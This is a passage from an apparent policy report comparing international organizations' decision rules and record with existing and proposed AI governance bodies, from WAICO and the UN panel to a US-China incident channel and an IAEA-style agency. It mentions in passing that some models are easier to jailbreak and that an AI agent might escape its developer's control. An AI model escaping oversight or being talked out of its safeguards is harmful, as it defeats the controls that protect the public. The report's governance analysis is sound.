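The consensus rule cannot be the main reason some bodies stall, because most of the active ones use it too. Consensus is also common elsewhere. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded the decision rules of 219 organizations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus.

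Rivalry is a better predictor of stalling, but several bodies with rival members still function. Work stopped most completely where two members had an unsettled dispute and the work could not continue without new consent from both. This happened to SAARC's summits, the Arab Maghreb Union and the OSCE's monitors. Rivalry did much less damage where work could continue by default, as with the OSCE's budget and the Moscow Mechanism. APEC and the SCO needed new consent and usually got it, but mostly for texts that impose no obligations.

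The OSCE is the best evidence that the default matters, since its three rows cover the same members and years. SAARC and the Arab Maghreb Union are weaker evidence because they are the only two organizations in the table that stalled as a whole under a rivalry between leading members, and SAARC also has a dominant member, little internal trade and a weak secretariat. UNASUR fits least well, because its members fell out mainly over politics.

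There are too few cases to separate these causes. Even if each of the four conditions in the table were a simple yes or no, they could combine in 16 ways, or 64 with a dominant member and low trade added. The cases are also well known because they failed or succeeded conspicuously, so the comparison leaves out ordinary organizations that keep working under a mild rivalry. Studies of larger samples can partly fill that gap.

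### Secretariats and conflict in larger samples

Of the 70 economic organizations in Gray's study, about 52 percent were active between 1948 and 2013, about 10 percent were dead, and the rest were stalled. The main finding is that organizations were more likely to be active if their secretariat staff had real freedom to act and worked in an attractive city. Gray scored that freedom from 0, for no central institutions, to 5, for institutions that make the main decisions themselves. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay the US State Department gives its employees for living there, which was zero in Brussels and 50 percent in Freetown, Sierra Leone.

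ASEAN is an exception on both counts. Gray gives its institutions a score of 1 and lists extra pay of 25 percent for Jakarta, where its secretariat is based, but still classifies ASEAN as active. A strong secretariat therefore helps but is not necessary.

The same study gives some support to the idea that rivalry causes organizations to stall. Organizations whose members had more armed disputes with each other were more likely to be stalled in two of three statistical models. In the third, which included both secretariat measures and had the fewest observations, the effect was smaller and could have been zero. But the third model may understate the effect of rivalry. If two rivals stall an organization partly by refusing to let its staff act, a model that holds staff autonomy constant leaves out some of the damage the rivals did.

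Organizations whose members were in conflict were also less likely to be dead. Gray suggests that hostile countries may found organizations to prevent fighting and then neglect them. SAARC and the Arab Maghreb Union fit this pattern, since both have survived without doing much. The classification is generous, though, because it moves the Arab Maghreb Union from stalled to active in 2013, when its heads of state had not met for nearly two decades.

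Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied a sample of 150 organizations founded since 1815, of which 36 had died by 2014. In the full model for the years since 1945, organizations with more than 50 staff had about an 89 percent lower risk of dying in any given year than smaller ones. Only four large organizations died, three of them after upheavals such as the Second World War. But governments may hire more staff for organizations they already value, so hiring more staff would not necessarily save a failing one.

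Debre and Dijkstra found no significant link between armed conflict among members and an organization's death, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. It is compatible with a risk of death anywhere from a third of the normal level to about two and a half times that level. More importantly, they studied whether organizations die, and an organization can survive a war between two members without being able to make any decisions.

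The same caution applies to *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), which found that more than a third of the organizations created since 1815 had died. Debre and Dijkstra give the figures as 218 out of 561. Large organizations with varied members were more likely to survive, which is mildly encouraging for a global body that includes rivals. But an organization can survive while stalled, as SAARC has.

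In *What Leads International Organizations in Latin America to Be Active or Paralyzed?*, Lyra and Ribeiro (2022) compared 31 organizations in the Americas and looked for combinations of conditions that consistently led to the same result. They counted an organization as paralyzed if it had shown no activity, such as summits or reports, for three years.

UNASUR, the Bank of the South, CELAC (a forum of Latin American and Caribbean states) and ALBA (a left-wing alliance) were paralyzed. All four had small staffs, little autonomy and weak member states, and member governments attacked their legitimacy. The Organization of American States faced similar attacks but stayed active, with a larger staff and more autonomy. The lack of a dominant member able to fund the organization did not explain paralysis. The finding needs testing in other regions, because Lyra and Ribeiro added the attacks to their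 analysis only after two earlier versions had failed to explain paralysis, and because the contrast depends on a single organization that withstood them.

### Voting rules and output

The decision rule matters more in studies of output than it does in the table. Sommerer and co-authors measured annual growth in the output of 30 organizations between 1980 and 2011. Majority voting was associated with better performance whatever the organization's other features. Giving power to independent institutions helped mainly when outside groups, such as campaigners and companies, also had access. That access helped more under majority voting.

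Debre and Dijkstra found that organizations that vote by majority had a higher risk of death for roughly their first ten years and a lower risk after that. Of the 60 in their sample, 12 died, at an average age of 15. Outvoted members may be most likely to abandon an organization while it is young and offers them little.

Both results are hard to interpret because governments do not choose these rules at random. Members that trust each other are more willing to risk being outvoted, and they would probably agree more often under any rule. Governments also look for protection when they give up a veto. In a study of organizations created between 1945 and 2014, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that clauses allowing members to leave were more common under majority voting than under unanimity. Imposing a majority rule on two rivals might therefore cause one of them to leave rather than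 help them reach a decision.

### When a powerful member leaves

A member's departure may harm an organization less than one would expect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, examined 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. On average, a withdrawal did not raise the risk of death, but the departure of a founding member raised it to about five times the normal level in the following year. Some of those founders probably left because the organization was already failing.

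Economically powerful members left 51 organizations, of which 44 survived and five died. The statistical model puts the risk of an organization dying after such a departure close to zero, probably because none in the data died in the next year, so the size of that estimate means little. But the survival record is still strong. The United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011, and none died. One, the UN's industrial development agency, lost a quarter of its budget, cut staff and kept going with extra money from Denmark and Switzerland.

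An earlier working paper by the same researchers, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, looked at withdrawals by regional hegemons, including Brazil, Russia and the United States. Only two organizations that lost a regional hegemon later died. The paper also found that an organization's risk of death roughly tripled when a third of its members left, but this result did not hold up in the 2024 article.

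These findings do not mean that SAARC could easily manage without India, because India has kept its seat and its veto. A hegemon that leaves gives up its veto, and the remaining members can then reform the organization to win the hegemon back or unite without it. SAARC's other members have less room to do either.

### Low trade between members

Members that buy little from each other lose little when their organization stops working, and few companies will lobby to revive it. In the model of consensus, low trade reduces Lᵢ, the future loss that discourages a veto. Gray's study cannot test this explanation properly, because trade below the expected level is part of its definition of a stalled organization. It does find that organizations whose members have larger combined economies are less likely to be stalled.

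BIMSTEC is the most useful comparison, because its leaders have kept meeting even though its members trade about as little with each other as SAARC's do. Low trade therefore does not prevent summits, though it may help explain why neither body has achieved free trade. Rivalry can also cause low trade, as it partly does between India and Pakistan.

### How an AI body would differ

India can neglect SAARC because it has other partners and its neighbors have no substitute for India. The United States and China are much closer to equals in AI, and neither can find a substitute for the other in a global agreement. A body that included both would avoid having a single dominant member, but near-equality between rivals did not keep the Arab Maghreb Union from stalling. Close competition may also make each side more sensitive to small gains by the other.

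*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can also increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

Private companies develop most advanced AI, so a government that agrees to a rule must also make its companies follow it. Trade organizations have a similar problem. Gray cites an estimate that companies in Asia use only 24 percent of the region's free trade agreements, and even an excellent secretariat cannot make a company export. However, one company that ignores an AI safety rule may endanger everyone, whereas an unused tariff cut only wastes an opportunity.

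AI also changes much faster than most of the subjects in these cases. Antarctic Treaty members can wait two meetings for a new protection without the ice changing much. In that time, a rule on AI models could stop covering the most dangerous systems, so a default that keeps the old rule in force offers less protection than it does in Antarctica. Members could delegate the technical details to experts in advance, although rivals might then fight over who appoints them.

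Only a few states have leading AI companies or make the equipment those companies need. This reduces the number of governments that must agree, but it gives each of them a practical veto whatever the voting rule. The finding that most departures do little harm therefore applies poorly to AI bodies. The International Bauxite Association is a closer parallel. It represented producers of the ore used to make aluminum, and it dissolved after Australia, which supplied 30 percent of the world's bauxite, decided to leave.

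Inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil, which ABACC's inspectors can count and measure, because software is easy to copy and hard to see. Hatz reports two views of how far controls on advanced chips could solve this. Baker argues that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favor controlling chips, but they note that chips give off no radiation to reveal them. They add that once someone releases a trained model, others can use it without repeating the training.

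A danger that both sides share could make an AI body easier to run than SAARC, especially if the precautions burden both sides about equally. Suppose a testing agreement reduces the chance of an accident and is worth 10 to each of two rivals. Their gains are equal, so both accept as long as *k*, the weight each puts on the other's gain, is no higher than 1. But if the tests also delay each side's companies, and this reduces the benefit by 2 for A and 6 for B, the net gains are 8 and 4. B now refuses if *k* is above 0.5.

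States must also agree that the danger exists. Several of the works Hatz reviewed contrast the lack of international consensus about AI's risks with the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima, though even that reaction did not produce an early agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviewed, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

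### Six predictions for AI bodies

The cases support the following predictions with different degrees of confidence. The time limits are judgments, chosen so that each prediction can fail.

1. *Shared vetoes.* A body in which both rivals hold a veto will adopt voluntary texts and revise existing rules, but it will not adopt a new binding limit on AI development within three years of the first formal proposal. This applies if there is no limit by default and at least one rival sees an advantage in the activity. The Ross Sea reserve took four years with far less at stake. A limit that bound both rivals within three years, without an early expiry date or an exemption for their leading companies, would refute the prediction. An accident that frightened both governments is the likeliest way for that to happen.

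2. *Disputes kept off the agenda.* A ban on discussing a dispute will not keep a body working through a crisis over that dispute. The condition is that decisions require senior officials from both sides to attend, and that the dispute affects the subjects they are allowed to discuss. A quarrel over chip exports, for example, would affect talks on testing AI models. The prediction fails if ministers go on meeting and making decisions while their governments have suspended most other contacts. It rests mainly on SAARC, so one clear counterexample should count heavily.

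3. *Partial membership and weakest-link risks.* A group that leaves out a leading AI power can protect itself from a weakest-link risk only as far as the outsider's own care allows. The International Tin Council had a comparable problem when nonmembers produced so much tin that its members could not hold up the price. The prediction applies only if the outsider can build dangerous systems without the group's help, so effective control over the chips it needs would remove the condition. Evidence that the outsider had adopted the group's precautions without joining would count against the prediction.

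4. *Bodies without one rival.* Such a body will meet more regularly and sign more agreements than one with both rivals, provided that its strongest member wants results. Like-minded states do look for these alternatives. Haftel and Hofmann (2019), in *Rivalry and Overlap*, found that rivalries inside regional security organizations lead groups of members to cooperate on security through their economic organizations instead. BIMSTEC's slow first two decades suggest that excluding a rival is not enough. The prediction would be wrong if such bodies produced no more than those with both rivals over five years, or if they did equally well when their strongest member had little interest.

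5. *Standing mandates.* A power that needs no renewal will remain in use after relations between the rivals collapse, while one that needs their consent every year will lapse or shrink. For the first to survive, no step in its use can require consensus, its money must come from willing members or continue automatically, and it must be able to produce something without entering the objector's territory. If a rival managed to shut down a power that met all three conditions, the prediction would fail. It would also fail if yearly mandates regularly survived such a crisis without concessions. The OSCE supports both halves, but it is a single organization, and its members granted the Moscow Mechanism in an unusually friendly period.

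6. *Narrow checks by both sides.* Rivals will accept mutual inspection of one measurable thing, such as the number of chips in declared data centers, before they accept a general regulator. They are likely to do so only if their leaders have already decided to improve relations, each side has about as much to open as the other, and the inspectors can do their work without learning commercial or military secrets. ABACC is the model, but it is one success between two countries that may never have feared a nuclear attack from each other. If two rivals met these conditions and still refused for five years, or created a general regulator first, the prediction would be wrong.

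## The AI bodies that exist and what the record predicts for them

Governments have created several international AI bodies. In most of them, the United States and China do not both hold a veto, because one is absent, members decide by vote, or each government decides for itself whether to sign. Only the incident channel between the two countries requires the consent of both.

| Body | Members | Task | How it decides | Output so far | Predictions that apply |
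|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 states, with China and Russia, without the United States | Training, access to AI, common standards | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | Founding agreement, ratified by China | Bodies without one rival; partial membership |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU, with the United States, without China | Methods for testing AI models | Informal cooperation | Joint tests | Partial membership |
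| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | Yearly report; yearly discussion | Majority vote to appoint the experts | Experts in post, first Dialogue in July 2026 | Standing mandates |
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Declarations | Each government signs or declines | Four main declarations | Shared vetoes, in part |
| US-China incident channel | United States, China | Warnings of serious AI incidents | Both must agree | Agreement to set it up | Disputes kept off the agenda |

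### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories included China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

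Eight more states joined soon afterward. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 members. They include seven of ASEAN's eleven members but no EU member, and Pakistan and Algeria but not their rivals India and Morocco. Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, the number had reached 38 by November.

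Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO's council, in which every member has a seat, decides by consensus if it can. If consensus fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend.

| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all attend | Objectors who can block if all attend |
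|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

These figures assume that nobody abstains. Magliveras gives slightly lower figures for minimum attendance (13 votes with 29 members and one vote with three), but they hold only if one member present does not vote.

No single member, including China, can therefore block a WAICO decision. This removes the weakness that SAARC and ASEAN share, but it also gives the United States a strong reason to stay out. Although any state can join, the United States would have one of 39 votes in an organization that its main rival founded and hosts.

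China will probably have more influence than its one vote gives it. Members will pay on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into contribution classes. WAICO thus avoids the limit that equal contributions put on ASEAN's budget, but it may come to depend on China's money, and a council that outvoted China would risk losing it. Companies and individuals may also contribute if the council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes.

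The WAICO agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China was the first to ratify it, and its legislature did so on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. With two more ratifications, the organization could start with three members, any two of which could make every decision. Magliveras warns that this would defeat the purpose of an international organization. Still, the low threshold makes the agreement unlikely to remain out of force, as some Antarctic measures have.

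WAICO has few safety tasks. Its purposes include addressing AI risks collectively and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", but only in the civilian field. The functions Magliveras lists are mostly about matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, cooperating on research and open-source software, and coordinating rules and technical standards. They do not include inspection, model testing or incident reporting. China's first concrete promises were about training, including 5,000 places for people from developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

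The record suggests that WAICO will meet regularly and sign agreements, because it leaves out one of the two rivals and its strongest member, China, wants results. China's quick ratification is evidence of that interest. However, BIMSTEC took two decades to become active, and WAICO has not yet had time to do much.

WAICO cannot protect its members from a dangerous system that an American company builds, but it could influence how careful its own members are. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the researcher Veronika Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak", or talk out of their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that China wants its open-weight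 models, which anyone can download and modify, to become the world's default. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so WAICO's standards could also matter to countries outside it. If WAICO only speeds up distribution, it may instead spread models with weak safeguards.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes includes the United States but not China. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of them have a government institute or office that tests advanced AI models or studies how to test them. Kenya has also joined WAICO.

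The network has no treaty and cannot bind its members, so they have little to veto. They have mainly run joint tests. In the first, in 2024, several institutes tested the same Meta model to see how differences in method affected the results. Later exercises covered ten languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The work is useful because two governments can only compare their findings if they measure the same thing, but no company has to delay or change a model because of a joint test.

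In 2025 the network and its British and American members dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the joint tests but omits their original purpose. The change probably made it easier for the United States to stay, since the Trump administration disliked the earlier emphasis on safety.

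China has a counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence pivotal to how China governs its most advanced AI. The association brings together existing research institutions, so it does not exactly match a government testing agency. Even if it did, the network's members might hesitate to admit it, because a good test for a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in another country's computer systems, can also help someone develop that ability.

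Without China, the network's members can make their own companies' models safer but cannot make Chinese developers more careful. However, Chinese developers can use any test method the network publishes, even if their government doesn't join. If many did, that would count against the prediction about partial membership.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN secretary-general proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may come from the same country. Every year the panel summarizes research on the risks and benefits of non-military AI, but it may not tell governments what to do.

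The General Assembly adopted these terms without a vote in August 2025, but in February 2026 it had to vote on appointing the 40 experts. It approved them 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China, Russia and many American allies voted yes. The experts include two Americans and two Chinese.

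If consensus had been required, the United States could have stopped the panel at this point. A majority was enough, so the panel went ahead despite the objection of one of the two leading AI powers, much as investigations under the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism go ahead despite Russia's. The panel and the Moscow Mechanism can only produce reports, and neither can compel access. The panel's experts have no right to examine an unreleased model, so they depend on what companies and governments choose to publish.

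The panel is an imperfect example of a standing mandate, because the General Assembly will have to appoint new experts in three years. This takes only a majority, so no single government can make the panel expire the way Russia did with the monitors in Ukraine. Funding is a greater weakness, because the United States owes the largest share of the UN's regular budget, which members normally adopt by consensus.

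The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in 2027. Its chairs write a summary of each session, so the 193 member states do not have to agree on a text. Papua New Guinea did the same as APEC's chair in 2018, when the leaders failed to agree. Magliveras concludes that neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding law on AI, and found no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI.

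WAICO may give China more weight in these discussions. Blablová expects it to form a standing group that supports China's positions at the UN, and WAICO's 38 members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly. They may not vote together, since they include countries as different as Brazil, Iran and Kenya.

### Who signed at the AI summits

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. They have no charter or secretariat. The host drafts a declaration with the other governments, and each then decides whether to sign.

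| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024, ministers' statement | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declined | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley Park both countries accepted that the most powerful AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul ministers signed a statement promising to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

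The Paris declaration called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China and about 60 others signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A year later in New Delhi, 88 countries and international organizations, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom, endorsed a declaration mainly about wider access to AI and its economic benefits.

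The results only partly fit the prediction about shared vetoes. The United States and China both signed the general texts from Bletchley Park and New Delhi, and China stayed out when ministers moved toward thresholds. But the United States rejected the Paris text, which required very little, three weeks after President Trump took office. A change of government may matter as much as the strength of the wording. The prediction also came after all four summits, so even a good fit would be weak evidence for it.

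The declarations do not need consensus, so one country's refusal does not stop the others from signing. The Paris declaration went ahead without the United States, whereas Cambodia was able to stop the other nine ASEAN governments from publishing a communiqué in 2012 because ASEAN requires consensus. But a declaration may lack the signature that matters most. At a separate summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a nonbinding declaration, but the United States and China did not.

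### The US-China incident channel

The United States proposed an AI alert system to China on 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a system for notifying the other government of AI incidents that threaten national security. The experts it cites see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

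Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The next day, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the two countries had agreed to create the channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Both accounts can be correct if the governments agreed to the channel in principle and left the text for later. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next high-level exchange due by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

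On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later the talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the planned incident channel, what would trigger an alert or what would happen after one.

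These details will largely determine whether the channel is useful. If each government decides which incidents are serious, it can keep quiet about the embarrassing ones. A list of incidents that governments must report, such as the theft of an advanced model or the escape of an AI agent from its developer's control, would make it easier to recognize silence as a breach. The staff also need a way to hear from companies quickly, because a private developer will usually know about an incident before its government does.

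Rivalry gives a government some reason to withhold a warning. Suppose an alert would save the receiving country 10 and the sender 2. If the sender counts half of its rival's gain as its own loss (*k* = 0.5), it values the alert at 2 − 5 = −3 and withholds it. If the alert would save each country 10, the sender values it at 10 − 5 = 5 and passes it on. The channel should therefore work best for dangers that would also harm the sender, including the danger that the other side mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates. Repeated use might extend it to other incidents, since a government that never warns its rival cannot expect many warnings in return.

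Earlier contacts between the United States and China have often broken off when they were most needed. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China canceled several military talks and suspended others on unrelated subjects such as climate change. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The record supports starting before a crisis, though the habit of talking about climate did not stop China from suspending those talks in 2022.

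### Keeping chips out of the talks

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Stanciuc reports that the September proposal left out these controls. SAARC's founders similarly kept Kashmir off their agenda.

Excluding chips from the talks could cause some of the same trouble. The supply of chips limits how large a model Chinese companies can train and how widely they can run it, so chips are hard to separate from talks about testing. If American officials asked how much computing power a Chinese model had used, Chinese officials might suspect that the Americans wanted the answer to enforce export controls. The two sides also cannot trade easier access to chips for stricter testing if the talks exclude chips.

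But the comparison fails in some important respects. SAARC would have to amend its charter to lift the ban, but the United States and China can add chips to their talks whenever both want to. Bessent and He also lead the two countries' trade negotiations, so they can link chips to AI safety without putting both in the same document.

Each government can send an alert on its own, without a meeting, as long as someone on the other side receives it. A dispute over chips is therefore more likely to stop the dialogue than the alerts. The next major tightening of export controls will be a good test of the prediction about disputes kept off the agenda.

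### Different tasks or two blocs

One reason for optimism is that these bodies do different jobs. The UN panel summarizes the evidence, the network works out how to test models, WAICO trains people in countries with little AI of their own, and the incident channel is for emergencies. They do not need a common decision rule, and no government can stop all of them with one veto. WAICO also looks less like a challenge to the others if Blablová is right that, so far, it mostly groups together projects China was already running with individual countries.

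The pessimistic view is that two blocs are forming, each with its own institutions and standards. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes a Chinese research institute's analysis, which contrasts an open, multilateral approach around WAICO with an American one based on export controls and small exclusive groups. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization, sees a similar contest from the opposite side. He told CEIAS that China uses parallel institutions to make its own approach to AI, including state control of information, seem normal. Because the two sources favor opposite sides, their agreement that there is a contest is stronger evidence than their descriptions of it.

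Membership is less divided than the two-bloc view suggests. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network, American allies voted with China to appoint the UN panel, and the United States and China both signed in New Delhi. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's signing ceremony and called the organization a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

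The pessimists have a stronger case about limits. Even if each of these bodies does useful work, they cannot, alone or together, stop an American or Chinese company from building a dangerous system. The closest the two governments have come to a shared limit is a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement restricts only one use of AI and does not limit its development.

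## Proposed AI institutions and how they would fare

Researchers have proposed stronger AI bodies than the existing ones, including some that could halt the training of a dangerous model. Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new institutions and leaves open whether they should decide by consensus or by simple majority. The record of other organizations suggests asking five questions about each design:

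1. Who can block a decision?
2. Does the body still work if one rival stays out?
3. What happens if the members deadlock?
4. Can each side check what the other is doing?
5. What does a member lose by leaving?

The table gives short answers for seven designs, with the United States and China as the rivals.

| Design | Who can block | One rival outside | Deadlock | Mutual checks | Loss on leaving |
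|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agency modeled on the IAEA | Nobody alone on the board; five states at the Security Council | Sets standards but cannot inspect the outsider | Existing inspections continue | Yes, by international inspectors | Technical help, perhaps chips |
| Treaty that can pause training | In practice, the developer's own government | Ineffective | Unclear | Partly | The other side's restraint |
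| Certification with trade limits | Large markets, by ignoring the limits | Trade splits into two groups | Depends on whether certificates expire | Audits of national regulation | Trade with members |
| Secure chips agreement | Countries that supply the chips | Works while the outsider needs imports | Old list of chips stays | Chip registry and audits | Advanced chips |
| Allied development project | Mainly the United States | Designed that way | The leading funder probably decides | No | Shared models and computing power |
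| Joint safety research | Each partner, for its own work | Others continue | One project stops | Develops the methods | Little |
| Overlapping bodies | Nobody can block all of them | Some continue | Members try another body | Varies | Little |

### An AI agency modeled on the IAEA

In 2023 three founders of OpenAI called for an equivalent of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, to govern superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General Guterres supported the idea (Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one version of the agency, which would promote research, share its benefits, and check whether each country's AI regulation met common safeguards.

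The IAEA's board has 35 members, none of which has a veto. The agency's statute divides its members into eight regions. The outgoing board names the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then the most advanced member from any region that has none of those ten. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts 13 such seats. The full membership elects the other 22, spread across the regions, for two years.

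Each board member has one vote, and at least 24 must attend. Most questions are decided by a simple majority of those present and voting, but setting the size of the budget requires two-thirds. In an AI agency with these rules, the United States and China would in effect have permanent seats, because both would always be among the ten most advanced members, but neither could block a finding against itself.

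The IAEA cannot punish a government. It notifies the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force. China, Russia and the United States can each veto those measures, even though no country has a veto on the IAEA's board.

### The votes on Iran

The IAEA's board has repeatedly voted against Iran over the objections of Russia and China, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, DW and The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

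| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censure, June 2024 | 20 | 2 (China, Russia) | 12 |
| Finding of noncompliance, June 2025 | 19 | 3 (Burkina Faso, China, Russia) | 11 |
| Referral to the Security Council, September 2026 | 23 | 3 (China, Niger, Russia) | 8 |

All three resolutions would have failed under consensus. Each won at least 18 votes, a majority of the whole board, but none reached the 24 needed for two-thirds. An AI agency that required two-thirds of its whole board could therefore make few findings if many members preferred not to take sides.

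The June 2025 resolution concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. It was supposed to get inspectors more information, but Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant. Inspectors were due to visit a newly disclosed plant at Isfahan, possibly the new enrichment site, on the day Israel began bombing Iran. They canceled the visit, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

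The bombing began the day after the vote, so it is hard to blame the vote for everything that followed. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the Israeli and American attacks. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the IAEA should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of Iran's stock for a year and a half. The last known figure was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

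The vote thus reduced cooperation somewhat, but the attacks probably reduced it much more. Inspectors visited the undamaged power plant at Bushehr on 12 September 2026, three days after the board referred Iran to the Security Council, so the referral did not end the little cooperation that remained.

The IAEA's latest referral of Iran to the Security Council has also achieved little. After an earlier referral in 2006, the council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), action is unlikely this time because China and Russia oppose it. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general was still asking for access when the council met in October. The IAEA followed a similar procedure both times, but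 relations among the states with vetoes had changed.

An AI agency would face a harder test, because it might have to make a finding against the United States or China. Either could veto a penalty at the Security Council and keep inspectors out. Russia shut out American inspectors under New START, a treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments promised to keep to the limits, but neither could fully verify that the other was doing so.

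Belfield answers such doubts with a gradual approach. Governments would first test models, then develop their network of safety institutes and agree on safeguards at the AI summits. Monitoring and trial inspections of data centers would come last. Governments have made some progress on the first two steps, but these need little trust between the United States and China, and the later steps need much more.

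Founders would also have to allocate board seats well at the start. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved expanding its board from 35 seats to 43, but the change is still not in force because two-thirds of all members must first accept it (IAEA, *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*). A country that becomes important in AI after the new agency is founded could wait a long time for a larger board.

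### A treaty that can pause training

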